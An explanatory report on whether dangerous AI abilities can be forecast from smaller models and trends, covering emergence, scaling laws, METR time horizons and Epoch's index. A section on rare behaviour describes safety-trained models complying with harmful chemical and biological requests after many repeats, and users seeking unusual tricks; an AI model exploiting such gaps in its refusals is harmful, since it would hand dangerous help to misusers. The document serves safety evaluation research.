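Training many large models from scratch would have cost too much, so for a more realistic test they took Qwen2.5, a language model with half a billion parameters, and randomly reset its final attention layer and output layer. They then retrained 80 copies on news text mixed with 10 percent MMLU questions. One group of copies scored close to zero, and the other scored 25 percent or more. Retrained copies of a version three times as large consistently scored around 25 percent or better. The split in the smaller model's scores is less dramatic than it sounds, because the failing copies mostly hadn't relearned how to give a valid multiple-choice answer. But the copies also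 split into two groups by their loss on the MMLU answers, and a statistical test put the odds of such a split arising by chance below one in a thousand.

The copies' training losses, however, formed a single smooth hump. A developer that looked only at training loss wouldn't have known that some copies had learned the skill and others hadn't.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for what changes inside a model when it acquires an ability. They used Pythia, a set of small open models whose developers saved copies throughout training. For each size from 14 million to 410 million parameters, they used ten models trained from different random seeds. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence it had already seen once. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, while some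 of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied a lot between seeds.

The probability that a model assigned to the correct token stayed very low, then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. For most of the 143,000-step training run, these copies were 1,000 steps apart. Schaeffer's explanation doesn't account for this jump, because the answer is a single token and the metric is a probability with no cutoff.

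Baherwani and colleagues traced the leap to attention, the mechanism that determines how much a model draws on each earlier token when it predicts the next one. A model has many attention heads, each with its own pattern of attention. To continue a repeated sequence, it needs one kind of head that draws on the previous token and another that copies whatever followed the current token last time. When the researchers took the patterns of 16 heads from just after the leap and inserted them into the copy saved just before it, the earlier copy gained most of the ability. It already had almost everything else it needed, but had been drawing on the wrong parts of the text.

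These models are tiny by today's standards, and repeating a sequence is much simpler than planning a cyberattack. A complicated ability might depend on so many small skills that the sudden gains in each average out into a smooth curve. Or the task might remain impossible until the model has learned the last of them. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a theory of this second kind, in which models learn discrete skills and some tasks need a particular combination, and think it deserves more study.

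The current view is that some jumps are real and others are artefacts of measurement. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous metrics and inside models during training. An earlier survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), likewise found that gradual metrics smooth out only some of the jumps. It is still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms.

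A developer can at least check whether a jump is real or an artefact of measurement. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends scoring the task on a gradual scale, varying the prompts, removing any worked examples, and looking for changes inside the model that precede the visible jump. The last check could be the most useful for triggering a pause, but only if developers know which changes to look for. Baherwani and colleagues identified the relevant heads by comparing copies of the model from before and after the leap, a method that works only once the leap has happened.

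### When the danger is all-or-nothing

Even if progress is often smooth underneath, as Schaeffer's argument implies, the danger can rise suddenly. If a weapon works only when all 30 steps of making it succeed, the all-or-nothing score is the right measure of the danger. A model that improves smoothly from 90 to 99 percent reliability per step goes from usually failing to usually succeeding at the whole process.

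The smooth measure is still useful as a warning. In the Carnegie Endowment's example, a model becomes too dangerous once it gives a malicious person a more than 10 percent chance of success. For a 30-step task, by the formula, that corresponds to a success rate of about 92.6 percent on each step. A developer could set its trigger at 85 percent per step, when the chance of completing the whole task is still under 1 percent. A developer that tracked only completed tasks would probably see nothing until the model was very close to the threshold.

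The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured an ability of roughly this kind. It built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into and take over, which it estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never took over the whole network, while Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 and took over the network in 3 of its 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10.

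The average number of steps could have given some warning. Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard and an attempt ends at the first failure. A model that averages 16 steps would then get each step right about 95 percent of the time, and should finish the whole attack in roughly 22 percent of attempts. Opus 4.6 finished none, perhaps because the later steps are harder or perhaps through bad luck, but the calculation would have suggested that complete attacks were close while the all-or-nothing score was still zero. (The simulated network had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-defended company would be a harder target.)

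This approach works only if somebody has picked the right task and divided it into the right steps. If the dangerous task really has 10 steps, a model that succeeds at each step 79 percent of the time already has a 10 percent chance of completing the whole task, so the trigger at 85 percent per step fires too late.

Models can also recover from mistakes. Suppose the model that gets 85 percent of steps right learns to detect every failure and retry that step once, with the same chance of success. It would then get through each step 97.75 percent of the time, and its chance of completing all 30 would rise from under 1 percent to about 51 percent. Its first attempts would be no better, so a test of first attempts would show no change.

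Mistakes also aren't independent of each other. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested models on a very simple task. They gave the models a list of numbers and told them which ones to look up and add to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first step, but their accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because models that could see their own earlier mistakes made more of them. Seeing earlier mistakes didn't have this effect on models that reasoned before answering. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably carry out even four steps in a single turn, while R1, the version that reasons, managed more than 100. Most of this difference wouldn't have shown up in a test of isolated steps.

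Sinha and colleagues also rearranged the formula to give the number of steps, H, that a model can complete with probability s:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, and raising its accuracy to 99.9 percent extends that to about 693 steps. On a chart of single-step accuracy, this improvement is less than one percentage point and looks like a plateau. A developer that uses step accuracy as its warning sign should therefore plot the error rate, which falls tenfold, and use a test with enough questions to tell a 1 percent error rate from a 0.1 percent one.

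If an ability depends on the random seed, developers need to train several small models at each size to get a warning. Zhao and colleagues found that a few models succeeded at sizes well below the one where most did. If one in ten models learns a dangerous skill at some small size, a developer that trains a single model there has a 90 percent chance of missing it. With ten models, it has about a 65 percent chance of seeing the skill at least once. A developer can afford to do this with small models, but it can't train ten copies of its largest model to check whether the first result was typical.

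## Can performance on a particular task be forecast from weaker models?

Researchers can sometimes forecast a model's performance on a particular task from weaker models, mainly when the weaker models share its design and training text. In one of the best results, they forecast a model's score on school mathematics to within 3 percentage points, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. But performance on many tasks doesn't follow a curve regular enough to extrapolate, and researchers have tested these methods almost entirely on public benchmarks and on models that already existed.

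### From compute to loss to score

The standard method has two stages. A developer trains a series of small models and fits a scaling law that predicts the planned model's loss from its compute. It then fits a curve that relates the small models' losses to their scores on the task, and reads off the score at the predicted loss. This curve is usually S-shaped:

$$\text{score} = b + \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(\ell - L_0)}}$$

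Here ℓ is the loss, b is the score a model gets by guessing, and a is the difference between b and the best achievable score. L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between those two, and k, which sets how steeply the score changes with loss, is negative because scores rise as loss falls.

Suppose guessing gets 25 percent, the best achievable score is 90 percent, L₀ is 2.0 and k is −10. A model then scores 28 percent at a loss of 2.3, about 58 percent at 2.0, and 82 percent at 1.8. If the loss forecast is 0.05 too high, the score forecast is about 2 points too low at a predicted loss of 2.3, but about 8 points too low at 2.0. Small errors in the loss forecast therefore matter most while the ability is improving fastest, which is when an accurate forecast is most important for triggering a pause.

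Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, measured how well the loss-to-score curve works on its own. They fitted it to 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, then predicted scores on 66 tasks in new runs. Even with the true loss supplied instead of a forecast, the average error was 3.56 percentage points. Many of these scores don't vary much, so an error of that size can be substantial. On the MMLU exam questions, the curve was off by 3.6 points on average, while predicting the same average score for every model would have been off by 3.9. Errors were about four times as large for model families with a different design and training text as for repeat runs with a new random seed.

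Many tasks have no regular curve to fit. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project that had reported reliable scaling. They counted a task as regular if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks (39 percent) qualified. On the other 28, scores changed direction, jumped suddenly, were too noisy to extrapolate, showed no trend or got worse as models improved.

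Whether a task looks regular can also depend on the experimental set-up. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in one project but rose smoothly in another, which trained models on some of the same text but gave them more answers to choose from. Lourie and colleagues used data from only these two projects, so the 39 percent figure may not apply elsewhere. Still, a developer can't assume that a new test of a dangerous ability will be regular.

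OpenAI found that performance on one task, hindsight neglect, did not follow a steady trend as models grew. In this task, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible, regardless of whether it paid off. Earlier models had got worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 did far better than they had. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

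Rylan Schaeffer's 2023 paper traced many sudden jumps in performance to the choice of metric. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines why scores remain hard to predict even though loss falls so regularly. It follows the calculation of a multiple-choice score step by step, using five model families and twelve benchmarks.

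To score a multiple-choice question, the tester takes the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write, and divides it by the total probability of the listed options. The tester then marks the question right if the correct option has the highest share. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the initial probability correlated strongly with compute (above 0.75) for about 90 percent of the questions. After the division, this was true of only about 40 percent. Marking the answers right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

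Wrong answers make accuracy on multiple-choice tests hard to forecast. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-option question a 40 percent probability. If it splits the rest evenly, each wrong answer gets 20 percent, and the model chooses the correct one. If it puts the other 60 percent on a single wrong answer, it chooses that answer instead. A developer therefore has to predict how the probability of each wrong answer will change, as well as that of the correct one.

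These shifts don't cancel out over a large test, because moving probability from one wrong answer to another can change the result on some questions and not others. Even the Brier score didn't help much, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. So a gradual metric can remove a sudden jump from a chart without making the score much easier to forecast. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong answer separately, but those probabilities varied by several orders of magnitude even when the probability of the correct answer was the same.

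### Tasks in which the model writes its own answer

Programming and mathematics tests often have no listed options, so this particular problem doesn't arise. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from smaller models. The formula resembles a scaling law for loss, with the negative logarithm of the success rate in place of the loss:

$$-\log(\text{success rate}) = E + \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

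C is training compute, and the other letters are constants that the developer fits to its small models.

In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested a formula of this type on the Pythia models and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems. They used models trained with less compute to predict the results of the 12-billion-parameter model, which was trained with the most. The forecasts became reliable only when the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. The error then levelled off at about 10 percent of the logarithm of the share of problems solved. For a model that solves 2 percent of problems, the forecast would fall between 1.4 and 3.0 percent.

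The team also tried replacing compute with the probability that each model gives to a correct worked solution. The fitted constants then became stable using models with as little as a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute, although the forecasts were about as accurate overall as those based on compute. This method may be better suited to long-range forecasts, but the evidence comes from a single model family and 128 problems from each of two tests.

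### Using other developers' models

Training a long series of small models may be too expensive for a developer. Observational scaling laws, which Yangjun Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoid this expense by using existing models. Researchers collect public models' scores on many benchmarks and reduce them to a few underlying factors, which are roughly like a measure of general ability. They then estimate how these factors vary with compute, and how performance on the task they want to forecast varies with the factors. The method requires models that already have informative scores.

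Zhang, Jin and colleagues took this approach further in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), using about 7,000 public models. Models with the same pretraining compute can differ a lot after post-training, so for each amount of compute the team estimated a score that 98 percent of models should stay below, rather than an average score. For models pretrained with 10²⁴ calculations, they estimated this limit at 54 percent on a set of hard mathematics problems.

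They then tested whether boundaries fitted to older models held for newer ones. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. This is a weaker result than predicting scores to within 2 points. A 2-point error in coverage could mean that 4 percent of models exceed the boundary instead of 2 percent, which is twice as many as intended, and these unusually capable models are the ones a pause trigger has to catch.

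The boundary for mathematics kept rising. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the hard-mathematics boundary for a model with 13 billion parameters was 3 percent at the start of the data and 94 percent at the end. A forecast based on model size alone would have missed the entire improvement. Their tests across time compared models only within ranges of compute that the older models already covered. The method can help a developer estimate what others might achieve with a familiar amount of compute, but these tests don't show whether it works for a training run larger than any before.

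### When the small models all score zero

The hardest case for a pause trigger is an ability that none of the small models has. If they all score zero, many curves fit the scores equally well, including some that rise steeply at the next model size and others that stay flat for years.

In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues proposed getting a signal from the small models by fine-tuning them, which means training them a little more on examples of the task. According to *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), the researchers vary the number of examples and fit a law to how the score changes. They can then extrapolate back to zero examples to forecast how a larger model will perform without fine-tuning. The method requires suitable training data for the task and a family of models to fine-tune.

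Van Adrichem and colleagues make the task easier instead. They show the model part of a worked solution, either by giving it the beginning or by hiding some of the words, and measure how the score rises as they reveal more. Then they fit a single formula to all the models and all the amounts of help:

$$\text{score}(C,H) = \max\bigl(F,\; L + (A-L)\,\sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\bigr)$$

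C is the logarithm of compute (or of model size), H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. F is a floor for models too weak to do the task, L and A set the ends of the S-curve, and the β terms are fitted constants. To forecast a larger model's score without help, the researchers put in its compute and set H to zero.

The formula treats help as a substitute for compute. Suppose β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 6. Showing the model half the solution adds 3 to the sum inside the brackets. Raising C by 1.5, which means multiplying compute by about 32, also adds 3. So if a small model scores 40 percent with half the solution, a model with about 32 times its compute should score 40 percent with no help.

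The researchers' best forecast used Delphi, a series of open models all trained with the same recipe. They fitted the formula to models trained with at most 10²⁰ calculations and predicted the GSM8K score of one trained with 10²³. The forecast was within 3 points of the true score, 25.9 percent. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low, and including models trained with up to 10²² calculations only reduced the error to 12 points. Across Delphi and several families of post-trained models, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

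For the best Delphi forecast, the team gave the solution to a stronger model and let it influence each word the small model wrote, instead of showing the small model the solution directly. This requires a suitable stronger model, which the developer of the world's most capable model may not have. The forecasts also needed several training runs at most model sizes. With only one run at each size, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2, so chance differences between runs can make a forecast inaccurate even when the method is good. The main comparison excludes families in which every model scored zero on the original test, so it gives little evidence about false alarms.

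*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model predicts each next word of an expert's solution, rather than asking the model to solve the problem itself. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps once it has been given the steps before them. The team computed 80 such measures, such as how often the model's top guess matched the expert's word, with more weight on rare words.

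A combination of these measures ranked 18 reasoning models on six difficult tests with an average correlation of 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. The correlation for ordinary loss on web text was only 0.36. Du and colleagues had found that models with the same loss got about the same scores, but they had trained all their models on the same text. Even a good ranking doesn't forecast scores, so a developer couldn't use it to tell whether the best model will get 20 percent or 80 percent. When the team forecast scores, within training runs and over an 18-fold increase in compute, the new measures roughly halved the error of existing methods.

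### Forecasting the rest of a training run

Another option is to start the large run and predict its outcome partway through. Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network to do this. The network uses the model's scores so far and the probabilities the model gave to individual words in a sample of text. An average loss leaves out most of the information in those probabilities.

After the first 20 percent of a run, the network predicted later scores with an average error of 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for the S-shaped curve, even though only the curve was given the true future loss. The network also gave a range for each forecast, and these ranges were meant to contain 80 percent of the results. They contained 77.6 percent, so they were slightly too narrow.

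If a training run takes 100 days, this method could give a forecast on day 20 and leave 80 days to stop or prepare. That is useful lead time, but the forecast would come too late for a developer that wants to finish its safeguards before starting the run. The largest model in the tests had 12 billion parameters, and the forecasts covered only pretraining, so they would miss whatever post-training adds.

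### How much can very small experiments show?

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that scaling laws hold for models with as few as 4 million parameters, but only if researchers tune the training settings thoroughly. Researchers had come to distrust laws fitted to models with fewer than about 100 million parameters. When the team tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, it couldn't see a law. With 64 it could see one, but the predictions were poor, and it needed 256 to get an accurate law. Larger models are less sensitive to their settings, which helps explain why the laws had seemed to hold only at larger sizes.

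This greatly reduces the compute needed for careful experiments. One run of a model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs of one with 4 million. But the results from small models still have to be extrapolated. The laws worked for models about ten times larger than those used to fit them, but for much larger models, estimates from separate samples of runs disagreed, mainly about the lowest loss that any model could reach.

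Lourie and colleagues conclude that small experiments are already good for comparing model designs. If the training text stays the same, a design that needs less compute to reach a given loss should also need less to reach the corresponding abilities, even if nobody can predict what those abilities are. If the text changes, loss is no longer a reliable proxy for ability, and small experiments can only partly predict large-scale results. This seriously limits their use for a pause trigger, because developers do change their training data, and a trigger has to identify the dangerous ability.

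### Forecasting rare behaviour

A developer also needs to know how often a finished model will do something it rarely does in tests. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that models with safety training may refuse a harmful request the first time but comply at least once if they get it thousands of times. A test that makes each request once can miss this behavior, which may still occur in use because a popular model answers billions of requests.

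Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to extrapolate from a small test. For each prompt, they measure the probability p that the model will behave badly. This can be informative even if it never does so during the test. They convert each probability to a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

Next, they take the ten prompts with the highest scores. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, statistical theory suggests that for many distributions its logarithm is close to a straight line among the highest scores:

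$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

The researchers fit a and b to the ten prompts. To find the score that one prompt in n will exceed, they set S to 1/n and solve for ψ:

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

They then convert this score back to a probability.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the line passes through a probability of 0.01 percent for the worst prompt in 100 and 0.1 percent for the worst in 1,000. The negative logarithm of the probability falls by a quarter between these two points, and the straight line implies that it falls by another quarter with every further tenfold increase in prompts:

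| How rare the prompt is | −log p | Probability of bad behaviour | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1 in a million | 2.91 | 5.4% | Forecast |

The team tested this on Claude models, using prompts that asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When it used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the test sizes, 72 percent were that close, and the forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, which is the more dangerous error in a safety test. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72 percent of the time.

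In these experiments, the larger set was at most a thousand times the size of the test. The team hopes the line continues to billions of prompts, but checking that would be extremely expensive. For most of the misuse forecasts, the team measured the probability of one harmful sentence or keyword, as an easier substitute for measuring all the ways a model could give useful instructions.

Forecasts were less accurate in a later test on real user prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

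The method works only if the line stays straight well beyond the test and the test includes every kind of prompt that causes the worst behaviour. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 uses an unusual trick that works very well on the model. A test with 1,000 random prompts would have a 99 percent chance of missing it, and the fitted line would then describe only ordinary prompts. A million real prompts would include about ten that use the trick. People who want to misuse a model also look for such tricks, and Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when users adapt.

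Schwarzer and Niekum propose training a model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast from ordinary tests. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the average squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, where they tried to change the model as little as possible, the typical improvement was about threefold. The method is promising for deciding whether to release a model, but it comes too late to help decide whether to train one.

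### From benchmarks to dangerous abilities

Most of these studies forecast exam answers, school mathematics or other public tests, not dangerous abilities. The models are also fairly small; the largest in the Delphi forecast has 25 billion parameters.

Few of these forecasts were made before the model existed. One exception is OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming performance, which the company recorded before training finished. More often, researchers take an existing family of models, leave out the largest model's score, and predict it from the smaller models' scores. This is a reasonable test, but because the researchers already have the results, they can try several formulas and publish the one that works best. A developer planning a new model has to choose a formula before knowing the model's score.

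Several methods also need data from close to the model they are forecasting. The formula for mathematics success rates needed models within a hundredfold of the target's compute, the neural network needed the first fifth of the run, and the boundaries from public models covered only familiar amounts of compute. Hints allow forecasts from weaker models, but they require a worked solution. To forecast a model's ability to make a biological weapon this way, somebody would have to write out a correct method, which would be dangerous in itself.

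Hacking may be a better candidate. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at AISI's simulated network attack costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model. At a 1 percent success rate, seeing one success would cost about $300,000 to $500,000 on average. The researchers suggest replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish it, so that weaker models succeed often enough to reveal a trend. They haven't yet tried this on long tasks like the simulated attack.

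Until somebody measures how large the forecast errors are for a dangerous task, developers should treat high and low forecasts differently. If a forecast based on small models is that the next one will probably pass a test for a dangerous ability, the developer has good reason to start building safeguards, since a wrong forecast would only mean doing some work early. If the forecast is that the model will fail, the developer should still test it during training, because half of the hinted forecasts were off by more than 4.3 points.

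## Have trends across successive frontier models held?

Trends across successive frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, have held for a year or two and then changed pace. Both of the best-known trends sped up in 2024, and forecasts that extended the earlier trends were soon far too low. The faster trend held until November 2026, when the record score arrived up to five months earlier than the trend predicted. By then, the dangerous ability to exploit software flaws had already moved about seven months ahead of its own trend.

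### What the two trend lines measure

A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100 percent. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) gets round this by combining many of them. Epoch, a research institute that follows AI progress, describes the usual method for a companion index of mathematics tests. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty b for each question, so that the chance of a correct answer is

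$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\bigl(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\bigr)$$

Here σ is the S-shaped function from the hints formula, and a sets how sharply question j separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty gets it right half the time. One more unit of ability raises that to 73 percent, and two more units raise it to 88 percent. Because some models have scores on both old and new tests, Epoch can compare a 2023 model with a 2026 model even if the two share few tests. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

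METR's time horizon has more natural units. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates how long a skilled person takes over each one. It then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\bigl(\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\bigr)$$

Here, t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the time horizon, or the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. As METR explains, a five-hour horizon means that the model can replace about five hours of human labour with a 50 percent success rate, usually finishing much faster. It doesn't mean that the model can work alone for five hours.

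The 50 percent mark is a convention, and it may be the wrong one for a pause trigger. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists GPT-5's horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent. Those two points give a β of about 0.56, and the same curve then implies a 10 percent success rate on tasks of about 34 hours. In the Carnegie Endowment's weapons example, 10 percent was already too dangerous. A developer that waited for the usual horizon to reach 34 hours would be waiting for almost four more doublings. (This stretches the curve well past the tasks it rests on, so the 34 hours is only a rough figure.)

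A trend line on either measure predicts the overall level that the best model will reach by a certain date, but not its level in any particular ability. For example, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an overall ECI of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, but 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. The six-point gap between mathematics and software equals about five months of progress at the recent rate.

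### How often the lines have changed

METR's original paper, from March 2025, found that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It mentioned that progress might have been faster since 2024, but only a handful of models supported that. By August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically.

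In January 2026, METR released a new version of the measure with more long tasks. On this version, the doubling time for models from 2024 and 2025 was about four months. METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, and the trend continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

Small differences in the assumed doubling time produce very different forecasts within a year. If the best model today has a five-hour horizon, the best model a year from now should reach about 16 hours with a seven-month doubling time, 40 hours with a four-month one, and 50 hours with a 3.6-month one.

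Epoch AI found a similar change in its own index, the ECI, where the best score started rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024. It also found that METR's horizons started growing about 40 percent faster that October. But this estimate uses data up to December 2025, 20 months after the ECI sped up. It takes time to tell a lasting acceleration from a few good models in a row, so a developer that relied on the trend could have used the old rate for most of those 20 months.

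Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked the acceleration more carefully. It fitted eight candidate curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity on a particular date, to the early part of the data and measured how badly each one missed the results from the next six months. It then added one more observation and repeated the test.

The team did this for four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale), the mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems. Progress had sped up on the first three. For those, the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

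WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted the data best. Epoch suggests that this may be because the test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, which isn't what developers have been training for. Also, only about a year of data came from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change. The three measures that did show acceleration focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and progress may have been slower elsewhere.

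The two-line result is less useful for forecasting than it sounds. Nobody could have drawn the second line before September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Several curves that bend steadily upwards fit the data nearly as well, and Epoch couldn't determine a precise growth rate. Forecasts from those curves may differ enormously over the next three years even if they are similar for the next six months.

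### Did the faster trend hold in 2026?

The trend in the best ECI score held closely until the summer. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Thirteen reasoning models had set a record in that time, and all were within about 2.2 points of the trend line, or about two months of progress. However, Epoch drew the line after seeing all 13 scores.

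The trend line in the same analysis forecasts a record score of about 168 for 9 November 2026, with a 90 percent range of 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 came out that day and scored 174, as Epoch reported in *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026). The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. The new score was at the top of the forecast range, and about five months early, since the line doesn't reach 174 until April 2027. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 about a week later, which makes it less likely that the jump was one lucky result.

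Some of those five months may be due to a change in the scale. Lee's article lists GPT-6 Astra at 166, and Epoch later gave it 169, apparently because it re-estimates old scores as new results come in. If scores at the top of the scale rose by three points after September, Fable 5.2 would have scored about 171 on the scale Epoch used for its forecast, and would have been only about two and a half months early.

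A general index can also stay on trend while one ability improves faster than expected, so a developer that watches only the index could miss the gain. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Epoch reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, though how much it had improved at finding them was less clear. Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class that Anthropic released in June, scored 162 on the ECI, within a point of the general trend.

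This comparison is imperfect because Fable 5 came out two months after Mythos Preview, and its safeguards sometimes passed a question to a weaker model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, this happened on about 8 percent of the tasks in one outside firm's index, so Fable 5's measured ability may be a little below its actual ability.

### Fast rises on single tests

Scores on individual tests have risen even more abruptly. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, in March 2026, people could solve all of it and the best models scored under 1 percent. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent with the standard test set-up and 100 percent with one adapted for OpenAI's models. If a developer had set a trigger at 80 percent, the model would have reached it only with the adapted set-up.

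The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI models on real freelance projects. A model gets credit for a project only if its work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best model at launch scored 2.5 percent. A year later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. So perhaps half of the year's rise came with one release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, singles out this result as a sign that the model can handle work that used to be impossible for AI.

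Mathematics is another example. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, and Fable 5 scored 88 percent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Anthropic released the two models less than seven months apart. Over the same months, the best ECI score rose from 153 to 162, close to its usual pace.

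Epoch's formula has the same S-shape as the loss-to-score curves, so if most of a test's questions are about equally hard, even steady progress in ability can raise scores from almost zero to almost perfect in half a year. A developer can expect this to happen on a hard test eventually, but can't tell much from a score of 1 percent about when it will.

### How well can anyone measure the best models?

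The time horizons of recent models are very uncertain. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR estimated about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, or about 3.6 doublings, which is 13 months of progress at the current pace.

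Long tasks are the main problem. In March 2026, METR had only about 230 tasks to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and none took longer than 30 hours. A model's result can often shift by a factor of two in either direction depending on which kinds of task happen to be common at a given length. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

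A few results can therefore have a large influence. *How to game the METR plot* objects that people were drawing conclusions about the whole future of AI from just 14 samples. Its example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which completed about 60 percent of tasks that take a person one to two hours, yet had an official horizon of 59 minutes. The model's failure on every task in the two-to-four-hour range had lowered the curve.

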